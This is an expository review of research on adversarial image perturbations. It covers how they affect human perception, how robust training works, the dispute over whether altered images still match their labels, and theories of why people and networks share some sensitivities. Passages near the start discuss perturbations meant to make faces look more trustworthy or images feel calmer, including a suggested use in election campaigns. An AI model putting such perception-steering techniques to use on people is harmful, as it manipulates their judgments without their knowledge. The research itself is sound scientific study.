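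The results of Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that a perturbation could make a photograph of a politician look slightly more like a cat. The researchers also ask whether one could make the politician look more trustworthy, but they did not test it. A direct test could follow the design of Experiment 4, with two versions of one face and small perturbations computed from networks trained on people's ratings of faces. No published study appears to have run such a test, but several have tested parts of the idea.

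Changes in contrast can alter impressions of a face without clearly changing its features. In *The dual nature of the human face*, Robinson, Blais and colleagues (2014) first had people rate the trustworthiness of faces with most of the detail hidden, and recorded how the ratings changed with the parts left visible. From these ratings they built filters that strengthened or weakened the contrast of the relevant areas. Twenty new participants then rated 50 photographs of real faces, each in its original form and two filtered versions. They rated faces as more trustworthy when the filter emphasised the details linked to trust, and less trustworthy when it suppressed them. Filters for dominance also changed how dominant the faces seemed.

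Robinson and colleagues suggest that an election campaign could use such filters on pictures of its own candidate and the opponent. However, the filters came from human ratings, without a neural network, and their effects were visible. The more trustworthy versions seemed to have smooth, healthy skin, and the less trustworthy ones had imperfect skin. The results are in standardised scores, so they don't show how many points the filters changed ratings by on the nine-point scale.

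Image-generating models can produce larger changes. In *Subjective Face Transform using Human First Impressions*, Roygaga, Krinsky and colleagues (2023) trained a model to edit a face toward a chosen level of apparent trustworthiness while keeping the person recognisable. In a study with 54 participants, most of those who judged each pair saw the intended change in 52% of the pairs made from real faces and the opposite change in 24%. The remaining pairs showed no visible difference or produced no majority. This 52% is a share of image pairs, so it can't be compared with the 52% of individual choices in Experiment 4. Most of the edits were visible, and some altered the person's apparent age or hairstyle.

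The closest test of subtle, model-made changes concerns emotion, and its result was largely negative. In *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media*, Gebhardt, Willardt and colleagues (2025) tried to make pictures less emotionally gripping so that people would spend less time online. They trained a network on 20,460 images to predict how pleasant and how emotionally intense people would find a picture, and used it to guide three kinds of edit toward a neutral, calm response. The first adjusted overall properties such as brightness and contrast, the second changed the picture's style, and the third could change its content.

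The network's predictions were closer to the target for the brightness and style edits than for the content edits. But the 56 people who rated the pictures found the brightness and style edits no calmer or closer to neutral than the originals, and worse in picture quality. The content edits made the pictures feel calmer and brought people's ratings to neutral, though those edits added clothing, aged faces, changed expressions or removed people.

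The edits that changed the network's predictions most did not have the intended effect on people, so they failed to transfer. This doesn't rule out the kind of attack that Veerabadran and colleagues describe, because Gebhardt and colleagues used one network instead of an ensemble, and their edits were not pixel-by-pixel perturbations. They also asked people to rate pictures, and ratings might miss a shift of two points that a forced comparison would detect.

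Gebhardt and colleagues then tested the content edits in a simulated social media feed and analyzed data from 182 participants. The edits had strongly changed ratings in the earlier study, but people who browsed the edited feed did not report significantly different emotions from people who saw the originals. They also stayed about as long. Among the 171 people who left before the time ran out, those who saw edited pictures left sooner (p = 0.037). This is weak evidence, because Gebhardt and colleagues had not planned the analysis and it leaves out the people who stayed to the end. The researchers also caution that a single rating given after browsing may have missed a real change in emotion.

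In *MindPilot* (2026), a program used each person's ratings of how they felt to choose which picture to show next. The average rating of ten participants rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from sad to happy. The program achieved this by finding pictures that people liked better, rather than by making faint changes to one picture.

Even changing how trustworthy a face looks might not affect what people do. Van der Biest, Verschooren and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness*, used deepfakes to animate the faces of advisers who looked more or less trustworthy. How trustworthy an adviser looked did not sway participants' perceptual judgments.

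Recordings of neurons provide the most striking evidence that faint changes can have strong effects. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) fitted a network to recordings from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys and used it to compute changes to photographs, intended to excite one recording site without affecting neighbouring sites. At one site, ordinary photographs produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second, while the altered versions produced an average of 514. The researchers describe the changes as nearly imperceptible.

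They did not test whether the altered pictures changed what the monkeys perceived or felt. They speculate that the effects might carry over to connected regions such as the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. They also suggest that many different patterns of activity in this part of the brain may correspond to the same perception. If so, a picture could greatly change the activity of these neurons without changing how trustworthy a face looks.

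## Stronger effects from robustly trained networks

Veerabadran and colleagues shifted people's choices by a few percentage points. Gaziv and colleagues changed most answers, using perturbations computed from robustly trained networks, which are trained to give the same answer when a picture changes slightly. With an L2 budget of 30, about 90% of participants' answers no longer matched the original photograph's category. When the researchers targeted a specific wrong category, participants picked it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

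With effects this large, the altered picture may have become a picture of something else, in which case the participants described it correctly. This was hardly a concern with the fainter perturbations.

### How robust training works

Ordinary training reduces a network's loss on photographs as they are. Robust training, also known as adversarial training, reduces it on the most damaging version of each photograph that a perturbation budget allows. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write this as a maximisation inside a minimisation:

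min_θ E[ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], where no value of δ exceeds 8/255 in size

Here f_θ is the network with parameters θ, x is a photograph, y is its correct class, and L is the loss. The inner part finds the perturbation δ that raises the loss most without changing any pixel value by more than 8 levels out of 255. E is the average over the training photographs. The outer part finds the parameters that minimize this average worst-case loss.

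Solving the inner problem exactly is impractical for a deep network, so the training program approximates the solution with an attack. For each batch of photographs, it runs the attack and then adjusts the parameters so that the network gives the altered pictures their original labels. Bartoldson and colleagues used ten attack steps per batch, so each round of training took about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

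Keeping the original label assumes that no perturbation within the allowed size changes what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues later found that this is false for some images.

The protection is also incomplete. Their best network, which held the record when they published, classified 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly but only 73.71% after an attack. The images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten classes. Protection weakens further when perturbations are larger than those used in training. Gaziv and colleagues relied most on a network trained against perturbations with an L2 size of up to 3, and they attacked it with perturbations ten times that size.

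### Why these perturbations look meaningful

A perturbation computed from a standard network usually looks like faint noise, but one computed from a robustly trained network often changes parts of the picture that a person would also use to identify it. In *L-WISE*, for example, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used such a network to make a moth in a picture look more typical of its species, which enlarged the spots on its wings. Researchers say these networks have perceptually aligned gradients, a property that Talbot and colleagues describe as closely related to robustness.

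A linear score with made-up numbers shows one way robust training could produce the stronger effect. Suppose a positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". One input measures ear shape and is 0.2 for cats and −0.2 for dogs. A thousand other inputs measure faint pixel patterns, and each is 0.002 for cats and −0.002 for dogs. If every input has a weight of 1, ear shape adds 0.2 to a cat's score and the faint patterns together add 2, so the score depends mainly on patterns that nobody would notice.

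An attacker who can shift every input by 0.01 lowers the ears' contribution from 0.2 to 0.19. Each faint pattern's contribution falls from 0.002 to −0.008, so the thousand of them together contribute −8, and the answer becomes "dog". Training against this attack keeps the weight on the ears but reduces the weights on the faint patterns toward zero, because relying on them does more harm than good.

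The gradient of a linear score is its list of weights, so after this training the gradient points almost entirely at the ears. To get the answer "dog", an attacker must now change the ears by more than 0.2, and a person would probably notice that change too.

The example illustrates the principle that robust training discourages a network from relying on differences between classes that are smaller than the changes the attacker can make. It doesn't explain Gaziv and colleagues' results in detail, because deep networks are not linear and the team trained theirs with an L2 budget instead of a cap on each value.

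### What happened when people saw the pictures

Gaziv and colleagues had reason to expect a large effect. In 2022, Guo, Lee and colleagues reported that units in the deep layers of robustly trained networks were about as sensitive to perturbations as neurons in the corresponding part of a monkey's visual system. Robustly trained networks still change their answers when a perturbation is large enough and well chosen. Gaziv and colleagues reasoned that if human perception resembles these networks, it should have similar weaknesses that nobody had yet found.

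The researchers compared four versions of the ResNet50 network. One was a standard network, and the other three had been trained against perturbations with L2 norms of up to 1, 3 and 10. The pictures belonged to nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. For each photograph, the researchers computed one perturbation that pushed the network away from the right answer and eight that each pushed it toward one of the other categories. They used no human answers to make the perturbations. Elsayed and colleagues' attack had changed nearly every pixel by the same amount at each step, but this one made larger changes to pixels that had more effect on the network's loss.

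The researchers recruited 119 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, about three times as long as in the glance experiment, and no masking pattern followed it. After a blank screen, nine labelled buttons appeared in a random arrangement, and participants chose one with no time limit. Some trials showed only a blue circle or triangle. The researchers used these to estimate how often each person answered at random, and adjusted the scores for it.

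Perturbations from the standard network had almost no effect on people, even at a budget of 30. But 90% of answers left the original category when the perturbation came from the network trained with a budget of 3, so the size of the change can't explain the effect. The networks trained with budgets of 1 and 10 were less effective than the one trained with a budget of 3, though the difference was smaller for the budget of 10.

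As a control for the targeted perturbations, Gaziv and colleagues blended each photograph with one from the target class until the change reached the budget. At a budget of 30, a blend of two typical photographs is roughly 77% original and 23% target. People chose the target for these blends no more often than for unaltered photographs. When a network guided a change of the same size, they chose the target 60% of the time.

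The perturbations also worked on pictures from other sources:

| Starting picture | Answers that matched the chosen category, at a budget of 30 |
|---|---|
| Photographs from the main collection | 60% |
| Other photographs of the nine categories | 51% |
| Photographs from the internet and social media | 55% |
| Random noise | 70% |

The figure for noise needs careful interpretation because noise contains no object to compete with the target, and participants had to pick one of the nine categories whatever they saw. Gaziv and colleagues say that the pictures made from noise often looked unconvincing for some targets.

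They also tried to make one picture suggest two categories at once, such as frog and bird, so that about half the answers would go to each. The results were imperfect, but the network often combined features of both animals without placing them side by side.

The disruptive effect changed little when the researchers varied the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds. This distinguishes it from an error caused by a hurried glance, although 800 milliseconds is still a limited viewing time.

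People were still less sensitive than the networks. Gaziv and colleagues made a fair comparison by using a second network that, like the participants, played no part in making the perturbation. This network had the same design as the first but was trained from a different random starting point. The perturbation had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as it disrupted the second network.

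Gaziv and colleagues call these perturbations "wormholes" because each is a short path from a picture people put in one category to one they put in a very different category. The 90% figure suggests that most pictures have a wormhole to at least one other category. The researchers don't claim that every picture has a wormhole to every category, and the 60% figure suggests that some don't. Each picture needed answers from only two people to be counted, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any single picture.

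### Steering neurons

In later experiments by the same research group, altered photographs strongly excited single recording sites in monkeys' visual cortex. In that work, Gaziv and colleagues also tried to produce chosen patterns of activity across about ten sites at once while changing as little else as possible.

Across four experiments of this kind, the average change in the intended direction was about 2.7 standard deviations, roughly two and a half times as large as the unintended change. The network fitted to the recordings predicted fairly well which patterns would be easy to produce but overestimated how strong the effects would be.

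In one demonstration, the researchers divided the letters "MIT" into eleven columns and treated each column as a target pattern of neural activity. They applied the perturbations to sequences of pictures that imitated eye movements around a scene. When they plotted the average changes in neural activity side by side, the letters were recognisable.

The fitted network predicted that no single perturbation would work on every photograph, so each had to be tailored to its photograph, as in the experiments on people. The recordings support the idea that networks can find image changes that the visual system is unusually sensitive to. But a neuron's firing rate has no correct value, so a change in it is not an error.

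### Helping people see and learn

Talbot and colleagues reversed the attack by computing perturbations that raised a robustly trained network's score for the correct class, and asked whether these would help people. In the first test, 62 people identified 16 kinds of animal from pictures shown for 17 milliseconds. They were right 75% of the time with the original photographs and up to 84% with the perturbed ones. Three conventional ways of improving contrast and lighting did not significantly change accuracy, although they changed the pictures more than the perturbations did.

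The researchers then taught beginners to tell apart four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or two kinds of tissue from the colon. One group trained on randomly chosen, unaltered pictures. The other began with pictures that the network rated as easy, enhanced with an L2 budget of 8. The pictures became harder and the enhancement weaker, until the last two blocks of training used ordinary photographs. Both groups took the final test on unaltered pictures.

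| Task | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after L-WISE training | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moths | 47% | 60% | 25% |
| Skin lesions | 38% | 47% | 25% |

People who trained with the method also finished sooner, by 20% for moths and 23% for skin lesions. For colon tissue, their margin above chance was 33% larger than the other group's.

Enhancing the pictures raised accuracy to 58% for moths and 45% for skin lesions, even without selecting easy ones. Selection alone worked about as well, at least when the researchers shuffled the order of the pictures. Combining the two gave slightly higher scores, but the differences were not statistically significant. Most groups had only about 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

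The final test also helps in interpreting the attacks, because beginners who had studied enhanced pictures became better at recognising unaltered ones. The enhancement must therefore have drawn attention to features that real members of the class have, or removed distracting ones. However, Talbot and colleagues found that strong enhancement made harmless moles look like smooth, uniform blobs, which helps separate them from melanomas but hides how much real moles vary.

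### Pictures that divide people

Other researchers have looked for pictures that people disagree about. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated handwritten digits that networks found ambiguous. In one version, they steered the image so that one network would classify it as a "3" and another as a "7". They made the images with a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. They relied on this model to keep the digits natural-looking, so they did not need a robustly trained network.

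The researchers recruited 400 people and kept the data from the 246 who passed attention checks, which left 116,715 answers to 19,943 images. For close to 80% of the images, at least four fifths of the answers fell within the intended pair of digits. This figure includes images on which everyone agreed, so it measures how well the method limited answers to that pair, not how often it divided people. Each image received only about six answers, and the researchers counted an image as split even if only one person chose the second digit.

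In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues tried to control which digit each person would see. Eighteen people each gave 500 answers in a laboratory, and the researchers adjusted a separate network to imitate each person. For each of 18 pairs of people, they then made images that the pair's two networks classified differently.

The two people gave the two intended answers about 3 percentage points more often than with the earlier images. When they did, each was about 12 points more likely to give the answer intended for that person. A few hundred answers therefore contain some information about how one person's perception differs from other people's, but the tailored images made people disagree only slightly more often.

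In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to facial expressions, with 66 people and 1,678 generated faces. As with the digits, nearly 80% of the faces drew most answers toward one or both of the intended emotions. Adjusting a network to an individual improved its predictions of that person's answers by about 3% on average. They did not make faces intended to get different answers from particular people.

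### Whether the picture still shows the same thing

The main objection to calling Gaziv and colleagues' pictures adversarial examples for people is that nobody was fooled. If a perturbation adds enough of a bird's features to a photograph of a dog, "bird" may be the best description of the result. Talbot and colleagues found that the same technique helps people learn what a class looks like. This supports the objection because it suggests that the technique adds real features of the target class and doesn't just exploit a quirk of human vision.

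Gaziv and colleagues' case rests partly on how small the change is. A budget of 30 is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs, and random changes of that size do not disturb recognition. But L2 distance measures how much the pixel values change, and a small change can alter what a picture shows. Two short strokes can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8. The blending control has the same limitation, since it shows that most changes of this size do not alter the category, but the researchers used the network to search for the exceptions.

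Elsayed and colleagues gave each altered image the label of the unaltered photograph, and by that rule the answers would count as errors. They needed a rule because an altered image probably no longer corresponds to a photograph of any real scene, and its true class is hard to determine.

But the rule is reasonable only if people with no time limit would still give the original label. They probably would not for Gaziv and colleagues' pictures, since giving people 800 milliseconds instead of 100 made little difference. Using the original label anyway would assume the point in dispute.

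An experiment with much larger changes shows where that rule leads. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, changed CIFAR-10 images as much as possible while keeping the network's answer the same. An ordinary attack sets an upper limit on the perturbation and tries to change the answer. Borji set a lower limit and tried to preserve it:

D(x, x′) > ε and f(x′) = y

Here D is the distance between the original image x and the altered image x′, and f(x′) is the network's output, which must remain the correct class y. At the largest setting, an L2 distance of 16, pixel values changed by an average of about 74 levels out of 255, and the objects had become coloured noise. The network still assigned the original label every time, with almost complete confidence.

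In a pilot, five people recognised 85% of the unaltered images but only 8% of those with the largest changes, for which they answered "cannot tell" 83% of the time. The last two figures come from just 12 judgements, but the drop is too large to be due to chance. The pilot was too small to show whether these perturbations affect people differently from random noise of the same size.

If the original label is always correct, the network classified every one of these images correctly and people got nearly all of them wrong. That conclusion is hard to accept when a picture no longer shows anything recognisable. The rule works only while the picture still shows the object, and the size of the perturbation in pixel values isn't enough to determine whether it does.

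The answer also depends on what the experimenters asked. Gaziv and colleagues told participants to choose the category that best described the image, so someone who answers "bird" because the image now looks most like a bird has followed the instruction. The same answer would have been wrong if the question had been which animal stood in front of the camera. Even then, the evidence might be at fault rather than the person's perception, just as a skilfully forged signature can mislead someone who reads it correctly.

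### How often an attack changes the class

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to count the images that no longer fit their labels after an attack. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, labelled these altered images and marked each label as confident or not. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

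The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this standard, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive, because they seem to show an object of another class, and the rest ambiguous, because no object was clear.

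They estimate that people would correctly label 90.46% of the 10,000 attacked images. This assumes that people would correctly label the 7,371 images that the network got right, which the three participants did not see. On the images they did see, the participants were right about 64% of the time on average. Removing the invalid images raises the overall estimate to 96.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted from many training runs that the accuracy of robustly trained networks would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power. They see the match with the human estimate as a sign that the test limits accuracy, because some of its pictures no longer fit the labels used for scoring. The match is suggestive, but the human figure depends on three people who knew the project and on the assumption about the images they didn't see.

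The count of 727 may also be somewhat too high. People misidentified some of the tiny photographs even before the attack, so an image could count as invalid because it was already hard to recognise. Conversely, a lucky guess could make an image count as valid, although the researchers chose their criterion to make this less likely.

Bartoldson and colleagues describe the images that fool both people and the network in two ways. In one caption, they say the images show "brittleness in human visual perception", but in their analysis of the test, they treat them as flawed data that researchers should remove. People give a new answer under both descriptions, but only the first implies that the old answer is still right.

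A definition can settle this question in advance. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines adversarial examples for attacks with no pixel budget, such as changing an object's colour. One of its conditions is that the label people most often give must be the same for the original and the altered image. This is sensible when the target is a machine, because it excludes images that have really become something else. Applied to people, it allows an image to fool an individual but never a majority, so it excludes the images that most successfully lead people to a new category.

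### Which results show an error

An experiment can show that people made an error only if the correct answer stays the same after the perturbation and there is evidence that it does. Most of the large effects lack that evidence.

| Result | What could fix the right answer | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues, brief glimpses | What people say with no time limit | Some errors when people see a picture only briefly |
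| Veerabadran and colleagues, comparisons of two versions | Nothing, because neither picture shows the target | Sensitivity |
| Gaziv and colleagues, changed categories | The original label, which may no longer apply | Strong sensitivity, with error unproven |
| Wei and colleagues, ambiguous digits | Nothing, because the images have no original | Sensitivity, and differences between people |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, the 1,902 valid images | Recognition of the original object by other viewers | Possibly a few errors |

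The valid images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study are the most promising place to find errors that people make when they look for longer, because at least some viewers could still identify the original object. Their figures imply that the average person mislabelled about 17% of these images. But the same people also mislabelled more than a tenth of the full set of 2,629 images before any attack, so the perturbations account for only part of that 17%, perhaps a small part.

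Gaziv and colleagues' main finding about sensitivity does not depend on how the dispute over labels is resolved. Tests with random changes had suggested that people keep an ordinary photograph in the same category as long as the changes stay below a certain size. Using a robustly trained network to guide their search, Gaziv and colleagues found changes within that limit that led most people to choose a different category.

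## Why the same changes affect people and networks, and why people resist more

People can sometimes tell what a network responded to in an image that fooled it, which suggests that human and machine vision share some sensitivities. One explanation is that both pick up faint patterns that help identify objects. The reason people resist these patterns better is less clear, because most of the evidence comes from modified networks rather than from people.

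### Guessing what a machine saw

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) reversed the usual test by telling participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asking them to guess those answers.

Half of the eight experiments used 48 patterns instead of altered photographs. An evolutionary program had gradually changed each pattern until the network AlexNet confidently labelled it as an object. One was a round golden blob that AlexNet labelled a bagel. Other experiments used images resembling television static, handwritten digits with some pixels changed, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with misleading surface textures.

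Zhou and Firestone recruited 200 people online for each experiment except the last, which had 400. They reported the share of participants, and the share of images, for which agreement with the machine was above chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers used the same data to calculate the share of all answers that matched the machine's.

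| Experiment | Task | Participants above chance | Images above chance | Answers that matched the machine | Matches expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evolved patterns: the machine's label or a random one | 98% | 94% | 74% | 50% |
| 2 | Evolved patterns: the machine's first or second choice | 91% | 71% | 62% | 50% |
| 3a | Evolved patterns: guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 79% | 10% | 2% |
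| 3b | Evolved patterns: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 81% | 10% | 2% |
| 4 | Static: find the image that matches a label, out of eight | 81% | 100% | 29% | 12.5% |
| 5 | Altered digits: choose from the nine other digits | 89% | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| 6 | Photographs with a noisy patch: two labels | 87% | 100% | 73% | 50% |
| 7 | Rendered objects: two labels | 83% | 78% | 60% | 50% |

The columns differ so much because participants counted as agreeing with the machine if they beat chance by any amount. With 48 images and 48 labels, guessing gives one match on average, so two matches were enough. Half of the people with exactly one match counted too. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing by this measure. None of the 335 people in Experiments 3a and 3b matched the machine on even half of the images.

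A few images also accounted for much of the agreement. One of the evolved patterns looked like a chain-link fence, which is how AlexNet classified it. For 75% of the images in Experiment 3a and 79% in Experiment 3b, the label people chose most often was not the machine's. On average, the machine's label was the ninth or tenth most popular.

A blog post, *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, applied a stricter test to Experiment 1. It counted a participant or an image as agreeing with the machine only if the 95% confidence interval for agreement lay entirely above chance. The share of participants who counted fell from 98% to 81.2%, and the share of images from 94% to 85.4%. The agreement is therefore real. In Experiments 3a and 3b, people agreed with the machine about five times as often as they would have by guessing, but they still disagreed with it nine times out of ten.

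### What happened under stricter controls

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using simple cues such as colour to rule out labels. One evolved pattern, which the network labelled a volcano, contained a bright orange curve. "Volcano" is an easy choice if the other labels are unrelated to anything orange and curved. In their first experiment, they showed 100 people ten images with harder alternatives, which for this pattern were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Another 100 people saw the same images with random alternatives.

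When the alternatives were random, 49.8% of people's answers matched the network's. When the researchers picked alternatives that seemed to fit the images, 28.5% did, compared with 25% for guessing. Picking them this way was bound to reduce agreement, but the network had chosen from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, including the same alternatives, with more than 99% confidence. People could narrow the image down to a group of objects but could not pick out the network's label.

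The second experiment compared different images with the same machine label. For each of ten categories, such as "penguin", people in a preliminary study had picked which of five evolved patterns looked most and least like the category. New participants chose the machine's label more than 25% of the time for the most typical patterns and less than 25% of the time for the least typical. Some gap was inevitable because the researchers had used people's judgments to select the images. But the network was equally confident about both sets, so its confidence does not reliably predict what people see.

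Agreement also depended on how the images were made. In the third experiment, participants chose from ten labels. Their answers matched the machine's 26% of the time for patterns that fooled networks trained on ImageNet, but close to the 10% expected from guessing for patterns that fooled networks trained on handwritten digits. In the fourth experiment, the researchers used gradient steps to make static-like images. Participants did no better than chance at picking which of three images contained a named object, and they did not reliably agree with the machine on any single image.

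Zhou and Firestone proposed that an attack will tend to produce images that people find similar to the target class if its noise is visible and it fools many accurate systems. In their last experiment, which bears on this idea, Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. People chose the networks' label more often than chance when the alternatives were random, but less often than chance when the alternatives were labels that suited the image. The images resembled their target classes somewhat, as Zhou and Firestone predicted, but they resembled other things at least as much.

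### Why guessing a label differs from being fooled

People can guess a machine's answer without making the same mistake themselves. In the experiment with digits, participants could not choose the digit they actually saw, so they had to find another that could explain the machine's error. Success at this task shows that people can find a cue when told to look for one, but not that the cue would otherwise have affected what they saw.

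Experiment 3b avoided part of this problem by asking people what the picture was, without mentioning the machine's answer. About 10% of answers still matched the machine's, so the earlier result did not depend on the instruction to think like a machine. But participants had to choose one of 48 labels and could not say that the picture showed nothing.

Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone believing that a dog is in the sky. An ordinary image classifier can't express this difference because it must divide its confidence among the labels it has. People can't express it either when an experiment forces them to choose a label.

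### Patterns that are predictive but fragile

If an altered image contains real traces of its target class, it is less surprising that people can detect some of them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks rely on patterns that help identify objects in ordinary photographs but can be reversed by a small change. Standard training leads a network to use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person would notice it.

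They define a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, where ρ is greater than zero

A useful feature is robust if it still agrees on average after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each image:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, where γ is greater than zero

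Ear shape is a robust feature because it still separates cats from dogs after a small change to the image. A faint texture can also help separate them, but it is not robust because a small change can reverse it.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training a network on pictures that appeared mislabeled. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image toward a target class and gave it that class's label. A picture of a dog perturbed toward "cat" was labeled "cat", although people would still see a dog. If the perturbations were meaningless noise, a network could learn nothing about real cats from these pictures.

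With randomly chosen targets, the new network nevertheless classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every image of one class received the same wrong label, so that all dogs might be labeled "cat". Learning from the visible features would now lead the network to wrong answers, but it still classified 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly. It must have learned from something in the perturbations that also occurs in real photographs.

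This would also explain transfer. Networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn similar fragile features, so a perturbation that reverses those features in one network will often reverse them in another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The original perturbations most often fooled the designs that learned most from these pictures.

The theory predicts that a perturbation will push people toward its target only to the extent that human vision uses the same fragile features that networks use. The small shifts that Veerabadran and colleagues found in unhurried choices are consistent with a slight overlap. But the theory doesn't predict how large the overlap should be, and it would have been equally consistent with no effect on people.

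*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) divides fragile features into small patterns that normally accompany meaningful features and patterns that are accidents of a particular collection of images. People could plausibly be sensitive to the first kind, since those patterns are part of how the object looks. A person who never studied the collection would have no obvious reason to have learned the second kind.

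Some adversarial examples may not use predictive features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed examples from which a network could not learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of network parameters. Such bugs should have little effect on people, and an attack on a large ensemble of networks should mostly not rely on them.

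### The statistics of natural images

Veerabadran and colleagues propose a closely related explanation, that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle regularities in natural images, which the researchers call higher-order statistics. Average brightness is a simple statistic because each pixel contributes to it separately, whereas the way an outline continues across a picture is a higher-order statistic because it depends on how groups of pixels vary together.

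Their main evidence is that perturbations from two very different kinds of network influenced people. A convolutional network, whose design was inspired by the visual system, slides small filters across the image and combines the results in stages. A self-attention network divides the image into patches and lets information pass between any two of them. Researchers first developed this design for language, and it doesn't particularly resemble the visual cortex.

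Perturbations from the self-attention network influenced people at least as much as those from the convolutional network (52.5% targeted choices, against 51.5%), which suggests that people were not responding to the brain-like design of convolutional networks. Both networks learned from the same images, so the shared sensitivity may come from those images. This is an argument by elimination, and a more direct test would change the regularities in the training images and check whether the resulting perturbations still influenced people.

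In Experiment 5, Veerabadran and colleagues altered each photograph twice toward the same target class, once with each kind of network, using a budget of 16 levels. They then asked 396 people which version looked more like the target. Participants chose the self-attention version 10 to 13 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance (95% confidence interval).

The networks were about equally accurate on ImageNet, at 86.6% for self-attention and 86.3% for convolution, so accuracy doesn't explain the preference. The researchers also found no difference in brightness or contrast between the two sets of pictures. But the self-attention perturbations contained more edges, often along edges in the original photograph. The larger the difference in edge strength between two versions, the more people tended to prefer the version with stronger edges.

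That correlation was only 0.16, so edge strength explains little of the variation between images. Veerabadran and colleagues connect the result to reliance on shape. When a picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the self-attention network classified it by shape 46.9% of the time and the convolutional network 41.7%. Other research suggests that people rely on shape much more than texture.

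Participants may also have preferred whichever picture had more visible structure, without seeing more of the target class in it. Experiment 4 guarded against this by asking about two different classes, but Experiment 5 asked only about the class that both versions targeted. When the researchers used the two-class design to compare the networks, the difference was one percentage point, which was not statistically reliable (p = 0.062). The preference of 10 to 13 points is therefore good evidence that people notice structured changes, but weaker evidence that they see the target class in them.

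### Errors near every image

A third explanation does not depend on particular features or statistics. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that if any classifier sometimes fails on randomly degraded images, many of those images must be close to ones it gets wrong.

The simplest case is a classifier whose correct and incorrect answers lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary. Suppose someone adds random noise to an image, with a standard deviation of σ for each pixel value, and the classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy versions wrong. The distance d from the clean image to the nearest error is then:

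d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For an error rate of 1% it gives −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is about 0.23 away. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the noise typically moves it 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54. The nearest error is about 24 times closer than a typical noisy image because very little of the random change points toward the boundary.

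Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that the formula predicted the distance to their nearest errors fairly well. For one CIFAR-10 photograph, the predicted distance was 0.081, and an attack found an error at 0.159. For a photograph of a panda, the predicted distance was 0.246, and the attack found an error at 0.189.

A theorem extends part of this result to boundaries of any shape. If a classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy images wrong, where μ is less than one half, then at least half of the noisy images lie within a distance of −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) from an error. The theorem doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so Veerabadran and colleagues take it to apply to people as well as machines.

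People tolerate more noise than most of the networks that Ford and colleagues discuss, so people's errors could be further away. If a person reached an error rate of 1% only when σ was 0.5, a made-up figure, half of the noisy images would be within 1.16 of an error. In a CIFAR-10 image, that is an average change of about 5 levels out of 255, which is still small.

The theorem has two limitations when applied to human vision. It concerns the distance to an error from an image that is already noisy, so it doesn't guarantee that there is an error close to a clear photograph. It also assumes that the errors are a fixed set of images, whereas a person may answer differently when they see the same image again.

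The theorem also does not imply that people and networks share errors. It guarantees that errors exist nearby but does not determine their direction or which wrong answer results. A network might call a noisy dog a cat after one small change, while a person might call it a fox after a different one. This explanation can account for why human adversarial examples exist, but not for why perturbations computed from networks push people toward the same target.

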